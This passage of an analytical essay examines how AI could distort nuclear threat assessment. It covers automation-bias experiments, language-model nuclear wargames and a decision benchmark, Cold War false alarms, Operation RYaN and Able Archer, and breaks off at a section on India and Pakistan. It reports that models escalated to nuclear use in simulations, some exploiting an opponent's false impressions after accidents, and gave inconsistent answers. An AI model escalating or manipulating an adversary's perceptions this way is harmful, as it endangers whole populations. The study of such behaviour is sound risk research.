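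In the strike formula, believing that the rival's retaliation is automatic raises F, because a mistaken first strike would almost certainly bring a nuclear response. This favours waiting. But the belief also raises p, which favours striking, if the leader fears that the rival's machine will launch on its own false alarm. Such a system also gives its owner a reason to wait. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership. Soviet leaders therefore had less to lose by waiting out an uncertain warning, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

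### Would political caution stop a leader from acting?

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that a false warning would start a nuclear war. Whatever a warning system reports, leaders know that a mistaken launch would probably destroy their own country. They can also ask why the adversary would attack that day, when it would face retaliation. Even Sethi says that no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon, which preserves the basis of deterrence. Horowitz adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces want reliable weapons under their full control, so neither has much reason to hand decisions to an algorithm of doubtful reliability. Leaders can also reject advice to attack, as Kennedy did in 1962 when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

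The objection is persuasive about the decision to launch, but less so about the steps before it. A cautious leader may order an alert as a precaution. Conventional strikes on radars or command posts do not break the norm against using nuclear weapons, and a commander may choose the targets without knowing all their functions. By the time either president has to decide whether to launch, these steps may have destroyed sensors and given both sides real evidence of hostile preparation.

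Caution is also easier for some governments than for others. Horowitz concludes that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that their forces could retaliate after an attack. He suggests this may explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and why North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting. A leader who expects to lose every weapon within minutes has the same political reasons to avoid war as any other leader, but also has a strong military reason to act.

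History supports the sceptic only weakly. Barrett and colleagues found one case in calm times in which a mistaken warning reached the level of a leader's launch decision. It was caused by a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, and Russia's leaders held fire. Because one case is so little evidence, the chance that a leader would launch after such a warning still averages one in three in their model. They found no such case during a crisis, so they treated every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely there.

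## What do experiments with people and with language models show?

There have been too few false warnings to show how leaders would respond to one, so researchers have run experiments. Some measure how much people rely on advice from software, and others put language models in the role of national leaders and record the models' choices. Each tests a step between a false assessment and escalation, though none reproduces a nuclear crisis.

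### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. For example, an analyst might report a launcher because the software mislabelled a fuel truck. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents with American Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which killed three people. The batteries' automated tracking and identification systems failed, and established practice favoured leaving the automatic settings on.

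The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a program's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the program is more reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

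A nuclear warning system could lead operators to trust it too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Operators who have seen thousands of correct labels get little practice in doubting one, although dozens of false alarms may lead them to dismiss a real one.

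### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

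People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

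The differences are modest, and few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Still, the pattern matters for governments that train officials in AI, because a short course could leave those officials trusting it more than they did before.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often. The rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in the paper's tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. The discrepancy is unexplained, but the cadets' rate is a little over half the civilians' in both cases. In the easier rounds,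 where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to such errors, and suggest that military education may help.

That explanation is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The surveys were also three years apart, during which AI tools became much more familiar.

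Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. For civilians the rates were almost equal (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had randomised its answers. Relying on tested systems is usually sensible in an armed force, but an adversary could exploit the habit, since an analyst may be more likely to believe a decoy is real if it has fooled a well-tested classifier.

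An aircraft identification based on an outline is also much easier to check than a threat assessment. The cadets could look at the wings again, but an officer who reads that a rival "is preparing to attack" can't observe the rival's intentions directly.

### Wargames with vulnerable nuclear command

Doubts about one's own equipment do not necessarily push people towards a first strike. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran wargames with 580 players, in which some teams had a cyber weapon that worked against the rival's nuclear command and some had a vulnerability in their own. Fear about the vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons, though the vulnerability did encourage some teams to automate launches or delegate launch authority in advance. Overconfidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous because it encouraged more aggressive campaigns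 against the rival's nuclear forces.

These results count against the simplest version of the argument that a state will fire its weapons as soon as it fears losing them. They are less informative about false warnings, because the games tested the effects of doubts about command systems, not of forged evidence that an attack had begun.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments, published in 2024, that tested language models as crisis decision-makers. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models govern invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than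 the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

The most detailed study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne, 2026). It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in two-player games between the leaders of fictional nuclear powers, one technologically stronger and the other with the larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

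On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, declared what it intended to do, and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options adapted from Herman Kahn's ladder. The options ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. "Limited nuclear use", a strike on a military target, scored 450.

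In 95% of the games, at least one side reached a score of 450 or more. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the count is slightly too broad because it includes threats against cities, which score 850 even if no weapon has gone off. Payne notes that in three cases, a side made such a threat before any nuclear use. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

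GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It reached 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of its games with deadlines. In one of the games with a deadline, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training had raised the model's threshold for escalation without making it absolute, though he cannot check this from outside the company. The deadline may not be the only cause of the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings, including one in which defeat would mean the execution of the country's leaders.

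The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Full nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A real leader who destroyed the enemy's cities would still have to fear retaliation, fallout and the loss of allies. The results show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it, but they are weaker evidence of what the models would advise a government to do.

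### How well did the models predict each other?

The models' forecasts in Payne's study are more relevant to threat assessment than their moves, because predicting what an adversary will do is part of an analyst's job. The table gives the results by model, with errors in points on Payne's scale. A positive average bias means the opponent was, on average, more aggressive than the model predicted.

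| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Average size of forecast error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average bias | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Average miss when it underestimated | 172 | 135 | 179 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Claude was the most accurate and had almost no overall bias. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than occurred, an error that can cause a false alarm in a real crisis. GPT-5.2 tended to expect less than occurred, which can lead a government to miss a real attack. But an average bias near zero can hide large errors in both directions. When Claude underestimated its opponent, it was off by 172 points on average.

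The point differences need careful interpretation because the steps on the scale are uneven. A forecast that confused a large military exercise (40) with all-out conventional war (100) would be only 60 points out, while one that confused two neighbouring options near the top, a threat against cities and a final nuclear warning, would be 100 points out. The bias may also reflect which opponents each model faced. GPT-5.2 mostly faced models that were more aggressive than it was in open-ended games, while Gemini often faced the restrained GPT-5.2. With other opponents, the same prediction habits could have produced different averages.

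Several of the worst errors came from reading too much into past behaviour. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Gemini made a similar mistake. It wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but then predicted only another threat. The officials Jervis described also fitted new evidence to what they already believed, but Gemini did so just after writing down the correct alternative.

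The accidents tested how the models behaved when an opponent misperceived their actions. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and only the side that caused one knew it was an accident. The opponent saw what looked like a deliberate escalation. The models sometimes tried to exploit this false impression, though a government might be expected to explain the mistake quickly. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity. Gemini planned to use a similar false impression to secure the territory it had gained.

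### A warning of attack inside the game

One of Payne's scenarios comes close to an experiment on false warning. Before the first turn, the models received a briefing that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Since play had not begun, nothing the opponent had done in the game supported this warning.

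Gemini and Claude responded very differently. Gemini launched a full nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn of their game, reasoning that the time for pre-emptive action was running out. GPT-5.2 had by then issued three final nuclear warnings in a row, so Gemini also had actual threats to respond to. In its game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions because it reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the nuclear exchange it wanted to prevent, but it later escalated and won.

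The scenario said that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the warning, but a general profile of the opponent described intelligence confidence as "moderate with significant gaps". Claude was cautious because it relied on the profile's wording, which Payne may not have intended as a test. Without that wording, Claude might have been less careful. Payne did not run the game with and without the warning to measure its effect. Each pair of models played this scenario only once, so the contrast between Gemini and Claude could also be partly due to chance.

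### The same question, asked five times

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues tested language models with many short questions instead of a few long games. Their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark contains 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation, 25 concern arms control, 25 concern stopping another state's nuclear programme, and 25 concern whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers inserted the names of real states and, in some versions, sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

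In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Baidu's ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Almost all of these choices were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

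This result can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, because that figure counts games and the benchmark counts single answers. Payne's models made about 650 choices, or 31 per game. If the choices were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use at each one would produce it in nearly half of such games. Payne counts 28 choices at 450 or above before a game's final turn. Final turns could add at most 42, so between 4% and 11% of all choices were at that level. Payne's models were still more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but the difference is much smaller than the one between the headline figures. The deadlines and the reward for escalation probably explain part of what remains.

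The benchmark's most useful finding for intelligence work is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. DeepSeek mixed the two most often, at 42%. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and take opposite recommendations to their commander. A consistent model is not necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

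The results also depended on which state the model was advising. In otherwise identical situations, the average nuclear share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias. But an analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next may get an answer that draws on these associations. The same ambiguous evidence, such as a photograph, would then look more alarming if it came from North Korea than if it came from another state.

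Adding pressure to the wording had smaller effects. Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models. All the questions were in English, but Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

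The fixed list of answers also omitted options such as asking for another photograph, which may be the best advice in a real crisis. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

### When a generated scenario passes for a forecast

Staff officers may also use language models to imagine how a crisis could unfold. Planners have long written scenarios to prepare for surprise, without claiming that any of them will happen. A model can produce hundreds of scenarios in an hour, with maps, timelines and percentages, and a reader under pressure could mistake them for forecasts. The scenarios may also lean towards war, because models learn from writing on strategy. That writing focuses on escalation, since crises that ended quietly leave less to describe.

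Suppose an officer runs a model 100 times on the same border crisis, gets a nuclear threat in 20 of the runs, and reports "a 20% chance of a nuclear threat". The benchmark shows that such a figure depends heavily on the model, so ERNIE might have given 8% and GLM 23%. Payne's results suggest that adding a deadline to the description could change it much more. The 20% reflects the model and the prompt, not anything the rival has done. If it enters a leader's briefing, it can raise the leader's initial belief that an attack is coming and so make a later false alarm more convincing.

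This danger is plausible, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured whether reading a model's scenarios changes anyone's estimate of how likely an attack is. The scenarios could even lower that estimate if officers asked for peaceful explanations as well as hostile ones. A planner who had read several innocent reasons for a missile convoy might be slower to conclude that it was preparing for an attack.

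### How far do the results apply to a real crisis?

Nobody in these experiments faced real consequences. Fear of nuclear war seems to have made leaders more careful in 1962, and it could make an actual leader more careful than a cadet or a model. But it could also make an alarming report harder to question. Better simulations will not fully settle which effect is stronger.

Another limitation of the experiments with models is that they mostly cast the model as a leader or as an adviser recommending an action, whereas armed forces are more likely to have it sort reports and draft briefings. How aggressively a model plays a game may not predict how fairly it summarizes satellite evidence, since even a restrained model might leave out a caveat or hallucinate a detail. Newer models may also behave differently from the ones Payne and Jensen and colleagues tested. The sensitivity to wording probably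 carries over to other tasks and newer models, because it appeared in both long games and single questions and with models from several companies.

The largest gap is that none of these experiments put a forged report into the evidence, had an AI system summarise it, and then measured what a human reader believed. Horowitz and Kahn gave people wrong advice about a genuine picture, which they could check themselves. The accidents in Payne's study were real moves with a hidden cause. Jensen and colleagues asked models to take the facts of each scenario as given.

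### An experiment on the central claim

Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could give serving intelligence officers a file on an invented border crisis, with satellite images, intercepted messages and news reports. The rival would be preparing an attack in half of the files and dispersing its launchers for safety in the other half. Half of the officers would read a briefing by an AI system and half would read one by human analysts, with the same source material and deadline. Half of each group's files would contain one forged item, such as a video of missiles being fuelled. Every officer would then estimate the chance of attack and choose what to do, with waiting and asking for more evidence among the options.

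The main result would be the difference between the two groups in how much the forgery raised their estimates. If it raised the average estimate from 20% to 30% among readers of the human briefing and from 20% to 45% among readers of the AI briefing, the AI system would have added 15 percentage points to the error. If the AI briefing had flagged the video as doubtful, the estimate might rise less, which would support the opposite claim, that the AI system reduces the error. Comparing the two kinds of file would also show whether participants could tell a frightened rival from an aggressive one. A system that lowered every estimate would reduce the errors caused by forgeries, but it would also lead readers to miss real attacks.

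If individual estimates typically varied by about 25 points around their average, the study would need nearly 800 people, more than three times the West Point sample, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects. Recruiting that many officers would be hard, though having each one judge several crises could reduce the number needed.

In a final stage, the researchers could test the effect of correction by telling participants that the video was forged and asking them to estimate again. If the estimates stayed high, quickly exposing a fake would protect leaders less than the known cases of debunked deepfakes suggest.

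## What did false warnings do between Moscow and Washington?

Faulty equipment gave officers on duty false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, which no researcher has done as an experiment. The rivalry between Moscow and Washington is better documented than any other between nuclear powers. The records include declassified American files, East German intelligence papers and the recollections of Soviet officers. The KGB's archive is still mostly closed, so Soviet thinking is harder to establish than American thinking.

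### Four technical false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack to NORAD with 99.9% certainty. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than one from a missile, but the system's designers had not allowed for it. According to an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, as summarised by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, the radar station found the cause before NORAD had informed the president. It is uncertain how many minutes this took.

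At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning computers, and UPI (2019) reports that the computers treated the drill as real. Alarms sounded at several American command posts, but NORAD's computers fed them all, so the alarms did not independently confirm an attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and NORAD dismissed the alarm after about eight minutes.

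On 3 June 1980, US warning screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. A computer chip had failed. The changing numbers made operators suspicious, and the sensors showed nothing, but officers had already convened a threat assessment conference, the second level of review. Three days later, the computers produced almost the same false data. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers handled it below that level, though some bomber crews still started their engines. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to expect another false alert, but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

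Stanislav Petrov received a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on cloud tops for the launch of five American missiles. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Technicians also could not find the missiles on radar. Orlando writes that Petrov took no action, but the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* says he telephoned his duty officer to report a false alarm. Petrov later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he was certain the alarm was false.

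The alarms in 1980 and 1983 could be recognized as false because the attacks they showed were implausible. That test would not have worked in 1979, because the alarm came from a training scenario designed to look like a real attack, and only the sensors could show that it wasn't. Petrov's reasoning in 1983 could also have failed, since an attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have begun with just a few missiles.

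### How the KGB scored the danger

Petrov's alarm lasted minutes, but the KGB's Operation RYaN, whose initials stand for "nuclear missile attack" in Russian, searched for signs of a Western first strike throughout the 1980s. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov set the service's main objective as not missing an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The operation combined a computer model of the balance of power with reports from officers abroad.

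The fullest description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance without such a model. The program weighed about 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and the Politburo reportedly received results every month.

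The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage adds that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks, but the deletion hides who made this claim. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based plans on the scores, and called the model's influence on the Politburo's thinking "not clear".

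The score measured relative strength, and the KGB's analysts inferred intent from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained a decisive lead. A Soviet score of 50 would drop to 40, the danger line, if American power grew by a quarter while Soviet power stayed the same, even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. Most of the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that they found a numerical answer especially convincing.

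### Reports from officers who doubted them

Intelligence collection for RYaN relied on signs an officer could see or read about. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German records that include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. The indicators covered politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy, and many concerned activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. Earlier instructions required officers to check stocks in blood banks and watch the heads of churches and banks. Officers also had to monitor movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings, according to the Board.

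Former CIA officer Benjamin Fischer observes that some of RYaN's indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would itself have prepared for war. The United States would not have needed such preparations for a surprise attack, because about a third of its strategic forces were on permanent alert. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive finds the full list of indicators more sensible than its reputation suggests. For example, RYaN's watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

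Fischer found no sign that the KGB or its East German partner had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would mean an attack. This seems to contradict the American description of 40,000 weighted elements, but that description may concern the computer model, which compared national power, rather than the catalogue of indicators, which was supposed to reveal preparations for an attack. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf doubted that Soviet plans for computer analysis would work in practice.

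From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong, but the officers kept filing reports. In March 1984, the London station took a story about a cruise-missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

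A blood drive is about as likely in peacetime as before a war, so a report of one should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the likelihood of war. But KGB headquarters had asked its officers to look for blood drives, they found some, and their reports then seemed to justify asking for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called this a vicious circle. The officers' doubts could have broken it, but mostly alarming material reached Moscow, usually without a source or context. By August 1984, even a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence was worrying about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators.

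### Did Able Archer 83 bring war close?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 version used new message procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to full alert. Soviet war plans often called for using an exercise as cover for a real attack, so Soviet officers had reason to suspect that NATO might do the same.

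Some of the evidence that the Soviets took the threat seriously is military. According to the Board, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and all flights except intelligence missions stopped from 4 to 10 November. NukeWatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes a memo by the American general Leonard Perroots, who saw photographs of fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at an East German base. KGB headquarters also cabled orders to its stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending attack. The Board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned that the exercise would hide a real strike.

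Other documents show a broader fear of war. In June 1983 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about nuclear war through miscalculation, according to notes that the National Security Archive published. The conclusion of Fischer's CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) is headed "The War Scare Was for Real".

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that none of this amounts to a near-war. The claim that RYaN raised the alarm over Able Archer rests mainly on Gordievsky, whose recollections several later authors repeated as if they were separate evidence. The documents he smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed but do not link it directly to the exercise. Miles adds that Russian memoirs of the period do not mention Able Archer, and that historians who use Eastern archives tend to reach less alarming conclusions than those who rely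 on Western ones. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East German intelligence that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

Miles also describes RYaN in 1983 as little more than a research project, and the East German records support him on this. According to a summary of talks dated 7 November 1983, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told Wolf that Moscow had made no central decisions on RYaN yet. The KGB did not create a special division for it until July 1984, and had filled 50 of the division's 300 posts. Officers were already collecting indicators in 1983, but the system for interpreting them barely existed.

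Miles is more convincing about how close war came. No known document shows Soviet leaders considering a first strike that week, and American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for one. But his argument does not account for the alert in East Germany and Poland, which the Board knew about from sources other than Gordievsky. The alert could have become dangerous if the satellites had produced another false alarm like September's while it was in force.

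Washington misjudged the situation too. In May 1984 an American intelligence estimate stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought this far too confident. It recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and ask what would happen if they wrongly rejected it. Even an analyst who thought Soviet fear was probably propaganda would then have seen that ignoring real fear was the more dangerous mistake. During the exercise, Perroots had advised against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert. The Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had warned them that Moscow might be afraid.

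### The "dirty bomb" allegation of 2022

Russia's war in Ukraine has brought new false warnings. On 23 October 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and claimed that Ukraine might set off a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The American, British and French governments jointly rejected the claim. They feared Russia wanted a pretext for escalation.

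Russian officials then published photographs as evidence. Slovenia's government recognised one as its radioactive-waste agency's 2010 picture of old smoke detectors. At Ukraine's request, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited three sites that Russia had named. On 3 November the agency said they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

It isn't known whether Russia's leaders believed the allegation, and so misperceived Ukraine's plans, or were trying to mislead others about them. Either way, software that detects AI-made images would have been little help, because the Slovenian photograph, unlike the Putin deepfake, was genuine and only its caption was false. A program could have found the original by searching for earlier copies, but only an inspection could show what was at the sites. Getting that answer took 11 days from Shoigu's calls, and there was time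 to wait because the claim concerned preparations, not missiles already in flight.

### Attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and another drone targeted a radar near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, and hit nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly ten of those were destroyed. Ukrainian officials said AI could guide a drone that lost contact with its operator.

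Russia did not treat these attacks as the start of a nuclear war, perhaps because the Armavir radar faces south, while missiles from American silos would come over the Arctic. Its loss was therefore weak evidence of an American attack. A system that only counted damaged warning sensors would miss this, although its designers could include the direction each radar faces.

Responsibility was harder to judge. The White House said President Trump had not known about the bomber attack in advance, but Moscow had no quick way to verify this. Trump and Putin spoke by telephone three days later. If Russia had already been in a direct crisis with NATO, an AI system might have wrongly inferred from the real damage to Russia's nuclear forces that Washington was responsible, because the United States would have the strongest reason to target them.

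### Russian AI and a different idea of deterrence

Public evidence on Russian military AI consists mostly of plans and statements. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cites Putin's call in December 2022 for AI at every level of military decision-making. A year earlier, experts at a defence ministry research centre had recommended using AI to analyse the political and military situation and support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final decision. Russian specialists still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and command. Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has installed.

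Zatsepina mainly argues that AI systems could build in a difference between Russian and Western ideas of deterrence. In Western usage, deterrence mostly means threatening a response to keep an adversary from acting. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" and includes early steps to hold an adversary back. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western governments generally value transparency more.

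Suppose Moscow moves short-range missiles towards a NATO border to discourage the alliance from sending troops to Ukraine. Russian planners would consider this deterrence. A Western system might classify it as preparation for an attack if the system had no label for deterrence, like the classifier that could not recognise a dispersal for safety.

A Russian system could make a similar error about NATO. Russian military thinkers have developed the idea of "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent sees so that it makes the choice you want. If NATO published the dates of an exercise to reassure Moscow, a system built around this idea might classify the announcement as an attempt to lull Russia before an attack. On either side, the error could occur even when the system correctly applied its makers' doctrine.

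RYaN gives this argument some historical support, because its designers turned their own side's war preparations into a checklist for watching the West. But the difference between the two traditions is easy to exaggerate. NATO also moves forces to send signals, and Soviet leaders could recognise American restraint. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that Washington would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether systems built on the two doctrines would interpret the same military movement differently.

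### Would AI keep the checks that worked?

The most dependable way to verify a warning was to check the sensors directly. AI could strengthen this check by comparing satellite and radar data within seconds, and software that accounted for the positions of the Sun and Moon could have dismissed the alarms of 1960 and 1983. But in 1979 and 1980 the computers that processed the warnings were at fault. If an AI system merges the data incorrectly before anyone sees it, an operator who has only the merged result can't compare it with anything. Radar crews would still need a separate line to report that they see nothing.

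Software could also hide the clues that made people suspicious. In June 1980, the readings of two, zero and 200 missiles looked like a malfunction. A program that averaged them would have displayed 67 missiles, which would have looked much more like an attack. Petrov similarly drew on his knowledge that the system was rushed and unreliable. A confidence score would reflect that knowledge only if someone had built it in.

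Perroots's restraint is harder to automate because he had no rule to follow. An AI system that recorded both sides' movements could help an officer in his position by showing that the other side's alert had begun just before his own side's exercise.

The officers who wrote the RYaN reports doubted them. A language model that drafted the fortnightly report would remove the officer who might object, and it could find blood drives far faster than the London station did. The model could instead label every item with its source, so that headquarters would see at once that its cable "of strategic importance" came from a British newspaper.

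## What happened to information in the India–Pakistan crises?

Soviet and American leaders would have had up to half an hour to question a missile warning. A missile fired between India and Pakistan may arrive in five to seven minutes, and the two countries have fought each other far more often than the Soviet Union and the United States did. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count May 2025 as their sixth militarised crisis since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

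### Postures, red lines and television

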